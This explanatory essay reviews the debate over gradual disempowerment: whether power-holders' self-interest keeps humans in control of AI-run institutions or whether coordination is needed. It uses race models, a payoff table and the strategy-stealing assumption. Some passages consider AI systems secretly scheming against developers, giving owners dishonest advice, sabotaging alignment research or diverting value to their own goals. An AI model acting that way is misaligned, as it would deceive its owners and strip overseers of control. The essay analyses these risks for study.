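# Can self-interest keep humans in control of AI-run institutions, or is coordination required?

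## What is the disagreement about?

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture through many small handovers to AI. Companies, ministries and armies pass one task after another to AI systems that do it better or more cheaply, until people can no longer control the institutions they built. The idea comes from research on AI risk, where the better-known scenarios involve an AI system outwitting its makers and quickly taking over. Gradual disempowerment can happen without a sudden seizure of power or an attack by AI.

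Researchers disagree about whether things would go that far. Some expect the people at the top of these institutions to stop the process in time because each wants to stay in charge. Others expect everyone, including the people at the top, to lose control because of competition, the way institutions work and short-sighted choices, unless people act together to prevent it.

### The thesis and the reply

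Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud set out the concept of gradual disempowerment in January 2025. In the version for that year's ICML, a machine-learning conference, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, they argue that economies, states and cultures stayed roughly in line with human interests because they could not run without human participation. A firm that needs workers has to pay them, and a state that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to listen to them. People visibly steer these systems through votes and consumer choices, but on this account much of their influence also came from being needed, and AI removes that need.

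Once machines are more competitive than humans in labour, decision-making, art and even companionship, decision-makers at every level come under pressure to involve fewer humans, and those who give in eventually replace those who resist. People also cannot easily use one part of society to protect another. A company that gains by replacing its staff can spend the gains on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which weakens the state's position and brings the company further gains. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible and could plausibly end in human extinction. They also claim that making individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

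The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected to this last claim in an online discussion of the paper. He admitted that he had not read the paper in detail, but one of its authors conceded that the objection was obvious and that the paper had not directly addressed it. Greenblatt argued that if AI systems do what their owners want, shareholders and board members who want to keep their power will vote against any arrangement that would take it from them. "I expect individual powerseeking to suffice for individuals not losing their power", he wrote, stressing that the argument did not depend on coordination. He accepted that everyone could in principle seek power separately and still end up with almost none, because each person's efforts harmed the others and something non-human gained the power. But he saw no very plausible case for expecting this, and thought that the paper had not made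 one.

### A company with a board and no workers

A hypothetical delivery company can illustrate the dispute. AI systems do all the work, including planning the routes, driving the vans, setting the prices, negotiating the leases and writing the accounts. The only people left are the nine members of the board of directors.

A company's board has formal power, which is the legal or nominal right to decide. It may or may not also have effective control, which is the ability to set an institution's aims and to change or stop what it does, whoever does the work. If the directors vote to end overnight deliveries and the vans stop running at night, they have effective control, even though they don't make the deliveries themselves. Suppose instead that the directors read a quarterly plan written by an AI system and approve it because they cannot judge it, and that they would have no other way to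 run the company if they disliked the plan. They still have formal power but have lost effective control. They have allowed a handover, in which AI systems make the institution's decisions and no human can overrule them in practice.

Greenblatt bases his position on the distinction between doing the work and setting the aims. He doesn't object to letting AI systems make decisions, but is concerned with who ultimately gets to spend the profits. Tom Davidson goes further in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper. He writes that humans are selfish and often incompetent, so letting a well-behaved AI system make the decisions could increase people's effective control of their situation, and refusing to do so might be a grave mistake.

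Kulveit, replying to Davidson, doubts that formal power will keep turning into real power. His example is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from a chain of bodies that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. The king once had a large say in what the duties were and could spend the money. The office still collects in the King's name, but he now has no real say in the duties or the spending. The example shows only that someone can keep formal power after losing real power, which Davidson need not deny. But it does show that profits can still legally belong to shareholders long after ownership has stopped giving them much real power.

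Power-holders are the people with the most formal power over an institution. In the delivery company they are the directors and large shareholders, and in a state they would be the head of government and a few others. Power-seeking means acting to keep or increase one's own power, and it need not be sinister. A chair who insists on being able to switch off the route planner is seeking power. A chair who wants the company to grow so that no rival can take it over is arguably seeking power too. One of the paper's authors pointed out to Greenblatt that the slower the change, the harder it is to tell a power grab from ordinary growth.

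An AI system has single-principal alignment if it reliably does what one person or one organisation wants. (The participants call this "single-single alignment".) Kulveit presses Davidson on whether the systems should serve a person or an organisation, using the American government as an example. If its AI systems serve the state in general, he argues, officials may end up rubber-stamping what the systems decide. If they serve the president personally, the republic is moving towards dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would fight that. The delivery company faces the same choice. Systems loyal to "the company" might keep expanding it over the directors' objections, while systems loyal to the chair would leave the other eight directors with very little power.

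Keeping humans in charge may also mean giving up some speed or performance to make sure that AI systems stay under human control. This loss is usually called the "alignment tax". Our delivery company loses speed whenever it holds back a software update for a week of tests, or delays a contract until a director has understood it. A rival that skips both steps moves faster. Suppose that every board in the industry would like all companies to keep the tests, yet each board gains by dropping its own. This is a collective action problem, in which each party gains by acting one way but all lose when everyone does. The usual remedy is coordination, in which several parties bind themselves to a course that none would take alone. The boards might sign a pact, or ask a government to impose the tests on all of them.

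### What it means to lose control

People who write about losing control of AI seldom define control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) propose that an entity is in control if it can set goals that it could plausibly attain and that would not come about anyway, and can then attain them reliably. They distinguish the entity from the system it uses to reach those goals. In the example, the board is the entity, and the vans and software are the system.

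On their account, the board needs four things. It must be able to set goals and change them later. It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, so the directors must get accurate information about the business and their votes must affect what the vans do. The system must have enough capacity to cope with the range of conditions it faces, which is known as requisite variety in cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation. And the aims of the parts must fit the aims of the whole. A board can fail on any of these while keeping all its legal rights.

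Chin and colleagues also ask who is in control, and at what level. A shepherd with a good dog controls the flock without commanding each sheep. When an Air Canada chatbot promised a passenger a discount in 2022 that the airline's policy did not allow, the airline lost control of one conversation but still controlled its business. A less trivial case is Klarna, a payments company that reported in 2024 that AI assistants were handling two-thirds of its customer service chats. It shrank its workforce, but later admitted that it had gone too far and started hiring again. The cuts may well have reduced Klarna's capacity somewhat, but managers who can reverse a decision like that have kept effective control. They could reverse it because there were still people to hire who knew how to do the job. The directors of a delivery company that has employed nobody for twenty years might not be able to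 do the same.

Chin and colleagues argue that the board can lose control without anybody or anything else gaining it. For example, AI-generated fake evidence can overwhelm a court without any machine replacing the judge. Several parties can also lose control at once. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 count in which three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, so one failure could affect many firms together. This matters for Greenblatt's argument because he asks why power would pass from humans to something else, and humans might lose power without anything else gaining it.

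Losing control of a company falls far short of the disempowerment of humanity. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes three meanings of disempowerment. He is writing about AI systems that seize power, but the distinctions apply equally well to a slow loss. Domination is being under someone's illegitimate power. A basketball coach who decides who plays where, with the team's consent and for its good, has power over the players but does not dominate them. Incapacitation is losing the ability to build a decent life, with food, shelter, company and some meaning in it. Disenfranchisement is the human species losing its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

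Bales's definition of disenfranchisement oddly implies that humanity would not be disenfranchised if a single human dictator decided everything on a whim, since a human would still be deciding. Everyone else might still suffer domination and incapacitation.

### Three outcomes, and an argument at cross purposes

This could end in three ways. Most people might keep real influence over how they live and how their institutions act. Or there might be power concentration, in which a few humans hold nearly all power. In that case, the nine directors and a few hundred people like them would decide what AI systems do with the world's resources. Or nobody might keep influence, and the directors' votes would have as little effect as anyone else's.

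Greenblatt argues against the last of these, that no human would be left in charge. He expects some humans to have most of the power, and he worries separately about humans using AI to grab more of it. A commenter worked out that on this view most people would lose control while a few kept it, and asked whether that was desirable. By then the two no longer disagreed about what would happen. Greenblatt had already said that the typical person should not find his argument reassuring.

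Davidson makes the same complaint about the paper more systematically. He thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on AI systems that fail to do what people want or end with a few humans holding power. He can construct coherent stories in which all humans lose power even though AI systems are aligned, but after two days' thinking he guesses that these are ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Kulveit rejects this dichotomy. He thinks all humans could still lose out if "aligned" means only that a system does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well.

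I find Davidson's complaint fair as a criticism of how the paper argues.

Workers would lose income, and governments would lose interest in their citizens, in much the same way if a few humans kept everything, so evidence for either loss cannot show that those few will lose out too. Davidson himself takes one point from the paper that talk of coups leaves out: power can concentrate without anyone seizing it, because elites let markets and culture carry on and everyone else drops out.

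Loose use of the word "disempowerment" prolongs the confusion. The essay *Human empowerment in an AI society* uses it for a person losing agency, people imposing their will on others, and humanity losing its ability to steer. Because the word covers all three, both sides can be right. A reader could accept everything Greenblatt says and still want coordination for the sake of people who have no say in running the institutions.

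### If AI systems do not do what people want

Both sides mostly argue as if single-principal alignment were solved. Kulveit and his co-authors do this to show that a danger remains even then, which distinguishes their argument from accounts of AI systems with bad goals. Greenblatt does it to examine whether competition and bad institutions alone could strip all humans of power. He agrees that misaligned AI systems that seek power could do so.

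If AI systems are not aligned, self-interest does much less to keep humans in control. A director who wants to keep her power may get a wrong or dishonest answer when she asks an AI system which plan is safe for her. Her shares may earn money that the system spends on its own goals. Davidson relies on three things to protect human interests (aligned AI, formal power and human wealth) and grants that all three become much weaker if alignment fails, while competition still pushes people to rely on the systems.

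In a middle case, which he finds the most distinctive part of the idea, AI systems have no wish to take over but still serve people badly. In his detailed version, anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that deliver less than 1% of their value to their owners and divert the rest to other purposes. Davidson doubts this would last, because the millions of fast AI researchers available would either be aligned well enough to improve alignment further or be sabotaging the work, which is the familiar takeover problem. He allows that the middle case might persist if it is very hard to work out what people really want.

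One of the paper's authors replied to Greenblatt that talk of "solving" alignment is misleading in any case. An obedient system might tell the board that it can build a successor that will beat every rival and has a 90% chance of being aligned, and the board might agree. Even if a system is perfectly aligned, its owners take a risk in trusting it without strong evidence, which is likely to be expensive. Companies willing to ship whatever seems aligned would then have an advantage. If this is right, safety would still put companies at a competitive disadvantage after the technical problem is solved.

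### Where the answer turns

Which position is right depends on four points. One is how much a company or country loses to competitors by keeping humans able to overrule its AI systems, and whether that loss is one-time or ongoing. Greenblatt identified this as a crux, and he expects that accepting a one-time loss would do much to keep humans in control.

Another disagreement is about who really runs institutions. Kulveit thinks that the person nominally in charge of a state or a large corporation often serves it more than they control it. If so, a director's determination to keep her power may not have much effect on the company.

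What power-holders know and want also matters. Davidson expects them to have truthful AI assistants that warn them of what is coming. But he also describes a world in which people prefer AI systems that flatter them, companies sell those systems, and power-holders get no warning.

Finally, whether power-holders can act together depends partly on elite cohesion, meaning how far they share interests, trust each other and have common ways of settling disputes. Davidson first guesses that a few dozen people would be able to act together if AI helped them negotiate. He also gives an argument against this guess, which is that one country's AI could not verify another's without inspecting its training data and code, and no country would admit an inspector it had not verified itself.

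Whether self-interest is enough or coordination is required depends mostly on how harsh competition is. If it is mild, power-holders who run their institutions and understand their position can each look after themselves, as Greenblatt says. If it is harsh enough, even a board that fully understands its position and wants only to stay in charge can lose control, and it could prevent this only through an arrangement that also binds its rivals.

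## Why might each person's wish to keep power be enough?

Greenblatt made his case in pieces, over several replies to the paper's authors. At its strongest it goes like this:

1. Power-holders want to keep their power.
2. They can get AI systems that serve them reliably and advise them well.
3. They hold the votes, shares and offices that decide who runs an institution and how.
4. Keeping control costs them little.
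5. Therefore some humans keep control, without any agreement among them.

Hardly anyone disputes that people with power want to keep it, so the argument depends on the other three premises. Suppose the software running the delivery company recommends a new charter that would make its decisions final. Each of the nine directors asks her AI adviser how the charter would affect her position, learns that she could never overrule the software again, and votes no for that selfish reason. The charter fails, even though the directors have promised each other nothing and may loathe each other. Greenblatt expects real shareholders and board members to vote the same way, unless they make a huge mistake by their own selfish standards.

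The argument that self-interest is enough is convincing within a single boardroom, because a director who votes to keep her own power also helps the other directors keep theirs. Rival companies differ because one board's gain can be another's loss.

Greenblatt's argument only requires powerful people to ask a well-behaved AI system, at some point, where an arrangement would leave them. One of the paper's authors had objected that an organisation would be hopelessly slow if its AI systems only advised and humans took weeks to decide. Greenblatt replied that the systems could run the whole organisation. He doesn't believe powerful people would fail to ask for this advice before the organisations they run had deluded them. His argument would still work if many people were deluded, as long as a few were not.

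This is why he thinks "the question is who ultimately gets to spend the profits". If the chair of the delivery company can spend its profits on an opera house, even though that does nothing for the business, a human still has the kind of power Greenblatt cares about. In the long run, he says, the question becomes who decides what the world's computers do. Corruption and failed cooperation waste a great deal, but they mostly move power from some people to others. He asked why they would move it from people to something else.

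Greenblatt expects that an AI system loyal to a group of humans could seek power just as hard as one with no human masters. It would have to let those humans decide how its gains are used in the long run, and set aside a little to keep them alive. He noted that feeding everybody takes about 1% of the world's output today, and that the percentage would fall if AI made the economy much larger. Another participant called food a low bar, since keeping everyone as comfortable as they are now would take something like all of today's output. Greenblatt replied that he had only claimed that keeping people alive was cheap. That is fair, but the alignment tax, meaning the extra resources needed to make the AI system safe, could be much larger than the expense of food.

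### Copying the rival's plan

The claim that keeping control requires little sacrifice relies on an older idea, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from an argument in game theory. If the second player in noughts and crosses had a strategy that always won, the first player could put a mark anywhere and then follow that strategy as if she were the second player. Her extra mark could never hurt her, so both players would be certain to win. That is impossible, so no such strategy exists.

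Christiano's version concerns AI systems with goals of their own. Suppose these systems control 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. The systems have some plan for gaining influence, perhaps by building factories, buying land or lobbying governments. Suppose also that the humans are divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the rogue systems and an equally capable AI system that is loyal to the group. Each group can tell its system to do whatever the rogue systems are doing, but the group decides later how to use the influence it gains. If the plan works equally well for everyone, everyone's influence grows at the same rate, and humans still have about 99% of it at the end.

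The groups don't have to cooperate, and their members don't have to understand the plan. Unlike the result about noughts and crosses, though, this is an assumption, and Christiano describes several ways in which it can fail:

- If nobody can build capable AI systems that are loyal to humans, people have nothing to copy the plan with.
- Human bodies are fragile. An engineered disease can kill people and leave machines unharmed, so humans must spend on defence what their rivals can spend on growth.
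- Human minds are open to persuasion, which a rival can use as another kind of attack.
- People care about many things besides their influence over the distant future, and a rival that cares about nothing else can save more and expand more ruthlessly.
- People may hand their resources to a badly aligned system that seemed like a good idea at the time. Christiano added this one in the comments.

Christiano calculates how much influence humans could lose by spending on other things they care about. If the rogue systems spend their whole 1% on future influence and humans spend a tenth of their 99%, the two sides contribute 1 and 9.9 units, so the rogue systems end up with roughly 10% of the influence. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss, and a human majority might recover some of it by taxing savers.

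A participant in the discussion with Greenblatt applied the same reasoning to people who ignore their AI advisers. If only 1% of people listened, human influence over the future might fall a hundredfold, but not to zero. In his notes, Davidson considers a similar minority of sensible people who keep their share of the world's wealth while everyone else squanders theirs. He points out that this minority might own less than 1% of the wealth, and that if a vote decides what humanity does with its resources, they can't copy the majority's strategy because it depends on having more votes.

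In a comment on the original post, Wei Dai objected that an AI system that respects its owner's wishes will also respect its owner's mistakes, and that one common mistake is failing to understand a subtle plan and so refusing to copy it. Christiano replied that he had in mind broad instructions, such as to make money and keep the owner in control of the company and its profits, rather than specific ones, such as to start a car company.

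I think this reply works, but it depends on the second half of the instruction. A director who copies a plan she can't understand has effective control only if she can still stop it or redirect the proceeds. If a rival's plan succeeds because no human can interrupt it, she can't copy it and stay in charge, however selfish she is.

### If machines own nothing

Davidson makes the economic version of the argument. Some of a country's income pays people for their work, and the rest goes to the owners of capital, meaning land, buildings, machines and shares. If unpaid AI systems do all the work, all the income goes to the owners. As long as the owners are human, humans still get all of it, though far fewer of them get any. Davidson thinks Kulveit and his co-authors concluded too quickly that humans would lose economic power once they stopped earning wages.

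Even if AI systems did earn wages, he doubts they would get rich. Companies could quickly make more computers, so AI workers would multiply until competition pushed their pay down to the cost of renting their own hardware, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

A commenter objected that the same reasoning would imply that companies can never grow, since competition pushes their revenue down towards their costs. Yet some companies earn more than they spend, invest the difference and gain a lasting advantage, and AI systems might do the same. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to the systems' running costs, but he thought they might come close. The commenter also doubted that the tax would work, because an AI system can easily pass off its own consumption as a business expense, and Davidson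 considered this a distinctive worry.

He also sees no reason why competition would lead people to give property to machines. Someone who wants to get rich can let her AI systems trade all day unsupervised and still legally own whatever they earn.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge had argued against this picture in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), to which Kulveit referred Davidson. Millidge grants that humans might begin with all the capital and that the transition might be peaceful. He still expects their share to shrink, as the share of Europe's landed aristocracy did during industrialisation.

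One reason is that a technological upheaval changes what counts as capital. Land was the most important form of capital before factories were, and an AI economy might run on computing power or on things that nobody yet knows how to own. Buying a little of everything through an index fund may not protect investors from this change, because index funds mostly hold companies that are already large, and Millidge expects most of the growth to come from new ones. Many new companies need little outside money, so their founders keep most of the gains.

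Owners also can't capture all the value that AI systems create, because they would have to know exactly how much each system could pay for the use of their capital and charge it that amount. A landlord could come close with a tenant farmer, since people knew roughly what a field would yield. But nobody knows how much a new kind of business will earn, so some of the value goes to whoever runs it.

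Even small losses compound. If newcomers take 1% of the wealth in every round of growth, the original owners have about 90% left after ten rounds and 37% after a hundred. Millidge thinks incumbents keep less than half of their share each round. If they kept exactly half, they would have less than 1% after seven rounds, and faster growth makes the rounds shorter. The original owners could still become much richer in absolute terms, and Millidge thinks nearly all humans might live in great abundance while their share of the economy shrank towards zero.

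The value that leaks away from its owners could go to other people, as it did when industrialists overtook the aristocracy. For humanity's share to shrink, AI systems must be able to keep what they gain, and Millidge assumes a world of independent AI agents that build up their own capital. But he sees little direct economic reason to create such agents. He expects them to come from mistakes, hostile people or a slow growth in autonomy under economic pressure. If the law and the owners prevent such agents from emerging, the leaks he describes mainly threaten today's owners, who could lose out to other people.

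He also argues that humans could lose practical control of companies long before they lose ownership. Shareholders already have little control, because managers know more about the business and care more about it, and companies run by AI would be faster and harder to understand. This argument applies Kulveit's point about the King and the customs office to shareholders.

Davidson replied to the point about index funds that people wouldn't just hold funds, because AI systems would invest on their behalf, as venture capitalists do today. He thought this would fail only if the systems were quite badly misaligned. A reader commenting on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong made a more general version of this reply. The reader imagined an industrial revolution in which aristocrats hold some percentage of the capital, and the same percentage of industrialists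 and workers are wholly devoted to enriching them. The aristocrats would know as much as anyone about the new industries, their managers wouldn't cheat them, and they would probably keep their share. This argument applies Christiano's assumption to money instead of influence, and it depends just as heavily on loyal AI systems that perform as well as disloyal ones.

Another obstacle is legal. A commenter answering for Kulveit pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advisers were. Someone else replied that the same laws would shut out AI investors at least as firmly, so the few people with access would gain. *Capital in the 22nd Century* similarly notes that American retirement accounts couldn't hold xAI directly, although the sultan of Oman could. The restriction therefore gives little support to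 the thesis that all humans lose power, but it makes a concentration of power among a few people more likely.

The commenter made a better point about property rights. Kulveit had said that people who lived on capital or taxes would depend more on the state to enforce their claims. Davidson asked what would be new about that, since everyone's property already depends on the state. The commenter replied that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. Davidson's argument shows that people can keep their income while the institutions that protect it still work, but it can't show that those institutions will keep working.

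### What would have to break first

In a comment on the paper, Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, named three properties that he expected the world to keep. He argued that it would be hard to disempower humans completely as long as all three held.

The first is basic honesty from AI systems. Roger expects that developers who want to prevent blatant lying and tampering with measurements will be able to do so fairly easily. But he put the chance that AI systems able to replace humans would secretly scheme against their developers at perhaps 20%, and the chance of blatant lying for other reasons, despite some effort to prevent it, at perhaps 10%.

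The second is that no powerful society gives highly productive AI systems strong rights, especially property rights, until people are fairly confident that the systems share human values. Companies run entirely by AI might get the legal status of ordinary companies, but humans would own the surplus. The third is that there is no global war so severe that someone considers it worth starting a conflict with a decent chance of destroying humanity.

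If this holds, owners know what their AI systems are doing and can put them to other uses. Politicians can see when a system produces terrible results and can change it, even if they don't understand how it works. Roger accepts that if the world lost any of the three properties, the feedback loops the paper describes would make it hard to recover. But he thinks losing one would be catastrophic in many other ways too, so researchers might do better to protect these properties directly than to work on something as broad as gradual disempowerment.

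One of the paper's authors replied that outright lies weren't the main danger. Unethical businesses do much of their harm through ruthless optimisation and technically true statements, and he thought AI systems could do the same. He expected the limit on AI rights to fail first. He argued that even if the law never granted AI systems any rights, competition could lead people to hand them more and more decisions while oversight became harder. Another commenter suggested that an AI system wouldn't need legal rights if a willing human lent it a name and a bank account.

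The author added that he had very little idea what his own shares were doing, and that many chief executives didn't understand most of what went on in their companies. Roger agreed, but said that shareholders still do well out of companies, which is why people are happy to buy shares. He asked for a concrete story in which the shareholders lose their purchasing power and nobody else, including corrupt politicians, gets rich instead. He also asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to feed people rather than build gold statues of AI gods. Roger called his own position far from airtight, but his challenge is a good one. To show that all humans lose power, a critic has to explain what happens to the money and the votes, not just list the ways institutions already work badly.

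Davidson found it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would lose their power if they had truthful AI systems to warn them. In the worst case, he suggested, they could stay in a bunker during fierce economic and military competition and come out later to collect what their AI delegates had won.

This reasoning underlies Davidson's guess that, with aligned AI, total disempowerment is ten times less likely than the outcomes he fears more. This is only a relative estimate. Someone who put extreme power concentration at 30% and applied the ratio to that alone would still put the chance that no human keeps control at 3%, which is hardly negligible when the loss might be permanent. A critic told Davidson that a risk can be plausible enough to consider without being as likely as the most likely risks, and he agreed and qualified his wording.

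### Cowen's checks and balances

The economist Tyler Cowen was more optimistic in *Gradual Empowerment?*, a February 2025 post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He called the paper's argument one of the smarter ones he had seen, but was "very far from convinced" and asked when humans had ever been in control. He also expected AI ownership to be widespread, since people were already copying the Chinese model DeepSeek for very little money.

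Cowen's main argument was that societies hardly ever unite against anyone except extreme criminals, because there isn't enough collusion. Any one person would have almost no bargaining power if a society did unite against her, and this was true long before AI. Cowen saw no reason to expect more collusion from AI systems. Those in China and America seemed unlikely to work together against humans, and rich people don't conspire much across borders either. He thought "checks and balances forever" was by far the more likely outcome.

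This argument would be a strong reply to a prediction that machines will conspire, but the paper describes humans losing influence without any coordinated power-seeking, and a lack of collusion doesn't prevent that. It could even make things worse, because companies that can't collude can't agree to keep humans in charge. The past safety of lone individuals doesn't settle much either, since Kulveit and his co-authors think that societies looked after people partly because they needed them.

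Cowen's point about ownership helps the sceptics more. If many people own capable AI systems, no single mistake or seizure of power removes all the owners from control. Cowen also differs here from Greenblatt and Davidson, who doubt that everyone will lose power but readily imagine that most people will.

### What Greenblatt concedes

Greenblatt concludes that some humans keep control, but "some" could be very few. His argument is therefore compatible with the harms he accepts could happen. Power may be extremely unequal, nearly everybody might quickly be out of work, and explosive industrial growth could destroy most of the biosphere. He even finds it fairly plausible that more than half of all people would die in conflicts during the transition.

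Other writers who expect capital to keep its value find the result alarming. *Capital in the 22nd Century* considers a world in which AI does all the work and wars, deaths and other shocks no longer break up large fortunes. It concludes that a steep global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich became far more generous than they have ever been. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) warns of a static society with a locked-in ruling caste. It adds that such a society has less reason to care about humans, which makes a slow AI catastrophe more likely. So the outcome Greenblatt expects might not be stable.

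Greenblatt (2025) doesn't leave everything to self-interest. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, he recommends requiring AI developers to give other companies deep access to their models, so that these companies can compete to adapt the models to different users' interests. A chief executive may get a loyal AI system because she can pay for it or order it. Most people would depend on a rule like this to get one, and somebody with authority over the developers would have to impose it.

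Greenblatt also conceded that everyone's separate power-seeking could in principle leave them all with almost nothing. This bears on whether power-holders can do without coordination, since each director could vote sensibly, listen to good advice and still lose control because of what other companies did. He saw no very plausible way for this to happen. One of the paper's authors offered him an example, a simple contest between two teams in which only one insists on keeping its humans in charge.

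## Does competition punish institutions that keep humans in charge?

The two-team contest came from David Krueger, one of the paper's authors. Each team has some people and an AI system, and the people start in charge. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B gives its AI the same order but adds that it must make sure the team's people stay in charge. The team with more power at the end of the week survives. Krueger predicts that Team A will survive and that its people will no longer be in charge.

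If the teams are otherwise equal, A can use every plan that B can, including those that keep people in charge. A can also use plans that take decisions away from people, which B has to reject. So A never does worse than B, and it does better whenever one of those extra plans is the strongest. The strategy-stealing assumption fails here because B can't copy all of A's plans. And since the weaker team disappears, falling 1% behind is as bad for B as falling 90% behind.

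Although people like power, Krueger argues that some in A might still give such an order, because decision-makers who care most about their immediate political survival can feel powerful while they hand over more and more decisions. He also thinks that ideologies in favour of handing power to AI quickly are already emerging. One reckless team is enough to make B lose, even though B's people want to keep control and ask for exactly that.

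### A race with odds

Greenblatt called this a reasonable model but wanted to change a few things. He asked why both teams couldn't survive, how much power B would lose relative to A, and whether that loss would happen once or continue.

In his version, two AI companies compete at the start of a period of extremely fast AI progress. Company A only wants power to go to AI systems descended from its own. Company B wants its people to end up controlling as many resources as possible on average. Governments and everyone else do nothing. B is equally likely to be anywhere from 3 months behind A to 3 months ahead. Because of this spread, a tiny handicap only slightly lowers B's chance of winning, even if the winner takes everything.

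If alignment is solved, Greenblatt's earlier argument applies, and B's AI can seek power as hard as A's. B then gives up almost nothing and wins nearly half the time.

If alignment isn't solved, B has to work on it. Greenblatt supposes that B spends a month on safety, beyond whatever A does for commercial reasons, and that this has a 50% chance of success. B then wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which covers 2 of the 6 months in the range. To win and keep control, it also needs the safety work to succeed:

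2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

With no safety cost, B's chance was 1/2. The one-month delay reduces it to 1/3, and the risk of technical failure in the safety work reduces it again to 1/6, a third of the original chance. The delay and the risk each account for half of the drop.

A second month of safety work wouldn't help. B would then win only 1/6 of the time, so even if the work were certain to succeed, B would be no more likely to win and keep control than after one month. The result also depends on how close the race is. If the lead could be anything up to 12 months either way, B would win and keep control about 23% of the time after a month's work. If the lead could never exceed one month, B would always lose after that work.

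Greenblatt doesn't think this counts as gradual disempowerment. He thinks the problem is that B fails to align its AI and that A's people don't care about control. If they did care, he says, the companies could in principle coordinate, though it might not work. On his numbers, if both companies spent the month on safety, each with a 50% chance of success, neither would fall behind, and the chance that some humans kept control would rise from 1/6 to 1/2.

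### Paying once or paying for ever

Greenblatt thought he and Krueger disagreed mainly about how long the alignment tax, or the burden of making AI safe, lasts. He expected bearing it once to achieve a lot, and he thought Krueger believed it never ends.

A one-time loss of power and a lasting reduction in growth have very different effects. Imagine two institutions with equal power. If one gives up 30% of its power once and then grows as fast as its rival, it will have 70% of its rival's power for as long as they both exist. If it instead gives up nothing at the start but grows 5 percentage points a year more slowly, its power relative to its rival's after *t* years is e^(−0.05*t*). This drops below the first case's 70% after just over seven years, and is about half after 14 years and 8% after 50. Even a gap of one percentage point would leave it with only 61% of its rival's power after 50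 years.

AI could make this happen much sooner by shortening the time it takes for power to double. If two institutions start with equal power and one has a growth rate a tenth lower, it doubles nine times while its rival doubles ten times, and it ends up with half as much. That takes 200 years if the rival doubles every 20 years, but ten years if it doubles every year.

Some recurring burdens don't build up like this. If our delivery company tests each software update for a week, it stays a week behind. Delays add up when each step has to wait for the one before. Suppose B spends a month on safety for every generation of AI and needs each generation to build the next. B still leads after the first generation in 2/6 of cases, after the second in 1/6, and after the third in none.

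Greenblatt expects a one-time loss to achieve a lot because he thinks AI systems could take over the safety work. B would try to reach a point where its systems actively help its people keep power and make their own successors better aligned. Because B is in a huge rush, it might get there partly by trusting a system that may not be reliable. The systems might also fail to align their successors. Greenblatt still counts all this as a one-time loss.

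Krueger expects institutions that keep humans in charge to remain at a disadvantage even after alignment is solved, because proving that a system is safe will stay expensive and human decisions will stay slow. One of Krueger's co-authors, replying to Greenblatt, was less certain. He thought the outcome depended on how much people would have to sacrifice to avoid a race. Things might be fine if the sacrifice was small, but people might walk into the trap "with eyes wide open" if it was large.

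The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with Krueger but doesn't hedge. He argues that individuals, companies and governments that don't let their AI systems act autonomously will lose to those that do, unless some active coordination mechanism prevents it. He doesn't expect laws requiring human oversight to help much, because the overseers would know that they couldn't make good decisions, and anyone who argued with the AI or slowed it down would probably be replaced. He also thinks that stopping people from using AI is far harder than stopping companies from developing it, since everyone with a competitor has a reason to use it.

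The two sides often have different costs in mind. If a person has to approve every decision, the cost rises as AI gets faster, and Krueger and Mowshowitz are probably right that competition will punish institutions that require this. But people can have effective control without approving everything. A board might need to step in only a few times a year, which would be much cheaper. It would still need to know when to step in, and that requires the kind of evidence Krueger expects to be expensive. Neither side has measured this cost.

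### Twenty leaders

Competition can also make people give up control when everyone would be better off if they all kept it. Suppose twenty leaders each run an institution and can hand it over to AI. A leader who does so gains 5 units of power, taken equally from the other 19. With each handover, every leader also loses 1 unit, including the one who made it, because AI-run institutions make the world harder for any human to steer.

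| | None of the others hand over | All 19 others hand over |
|---|---|---|
| He keeps human control | 0 | −24 |
| He hands over | +4 | −20 |

If only one leader hands over control, he gains 5 units and loses 1. If all 20 do, the gains and losses between rivals cancel out, and each leader loses 1 unit per handover, or 20 in total. If he alone abstains, he loses 5 units to his rivals and 19 from the damage they do. Handing over leaves him 4 units better off whatever the others do, so all of them hand over and end up with −20, though they would each have had 0 if all had abstained.

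This can happen even if no leader is deluded or badly advised. A truthful AI adviser would tell each leader that handing over control leaves him better off, and that the same reasoning will ruin all twenty. Better information alone doesn't change the result, though repeated dealings or an agreement could.

A self-interested leader refuses to hand over control only if his own loss from doing so exceeds the 5 units he gains. The 19 units of damage he does to others don't affect his choice. The number of leaders therefore matters, because they share the damage. If a handover still did 20 units of damage in total but only three leaders shared it, each would lose about 6.7 units from his own handover and would refuse out of self-interest. With four leaders, each would lose exactly 5 and be indifferent.

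In Greenblatt's boardroom, the personal loss is large. A director who votes for a charter that lets software overrule her loses power, and no gain for the company is likely to make up for that. The same is true of a ruler who puts his bodyguards under an AI system he can't overrule. Klarna's cuts to customer service were a much milder case. The company suffered from its own mistake and started hiring again without needing its competitors to do the same.

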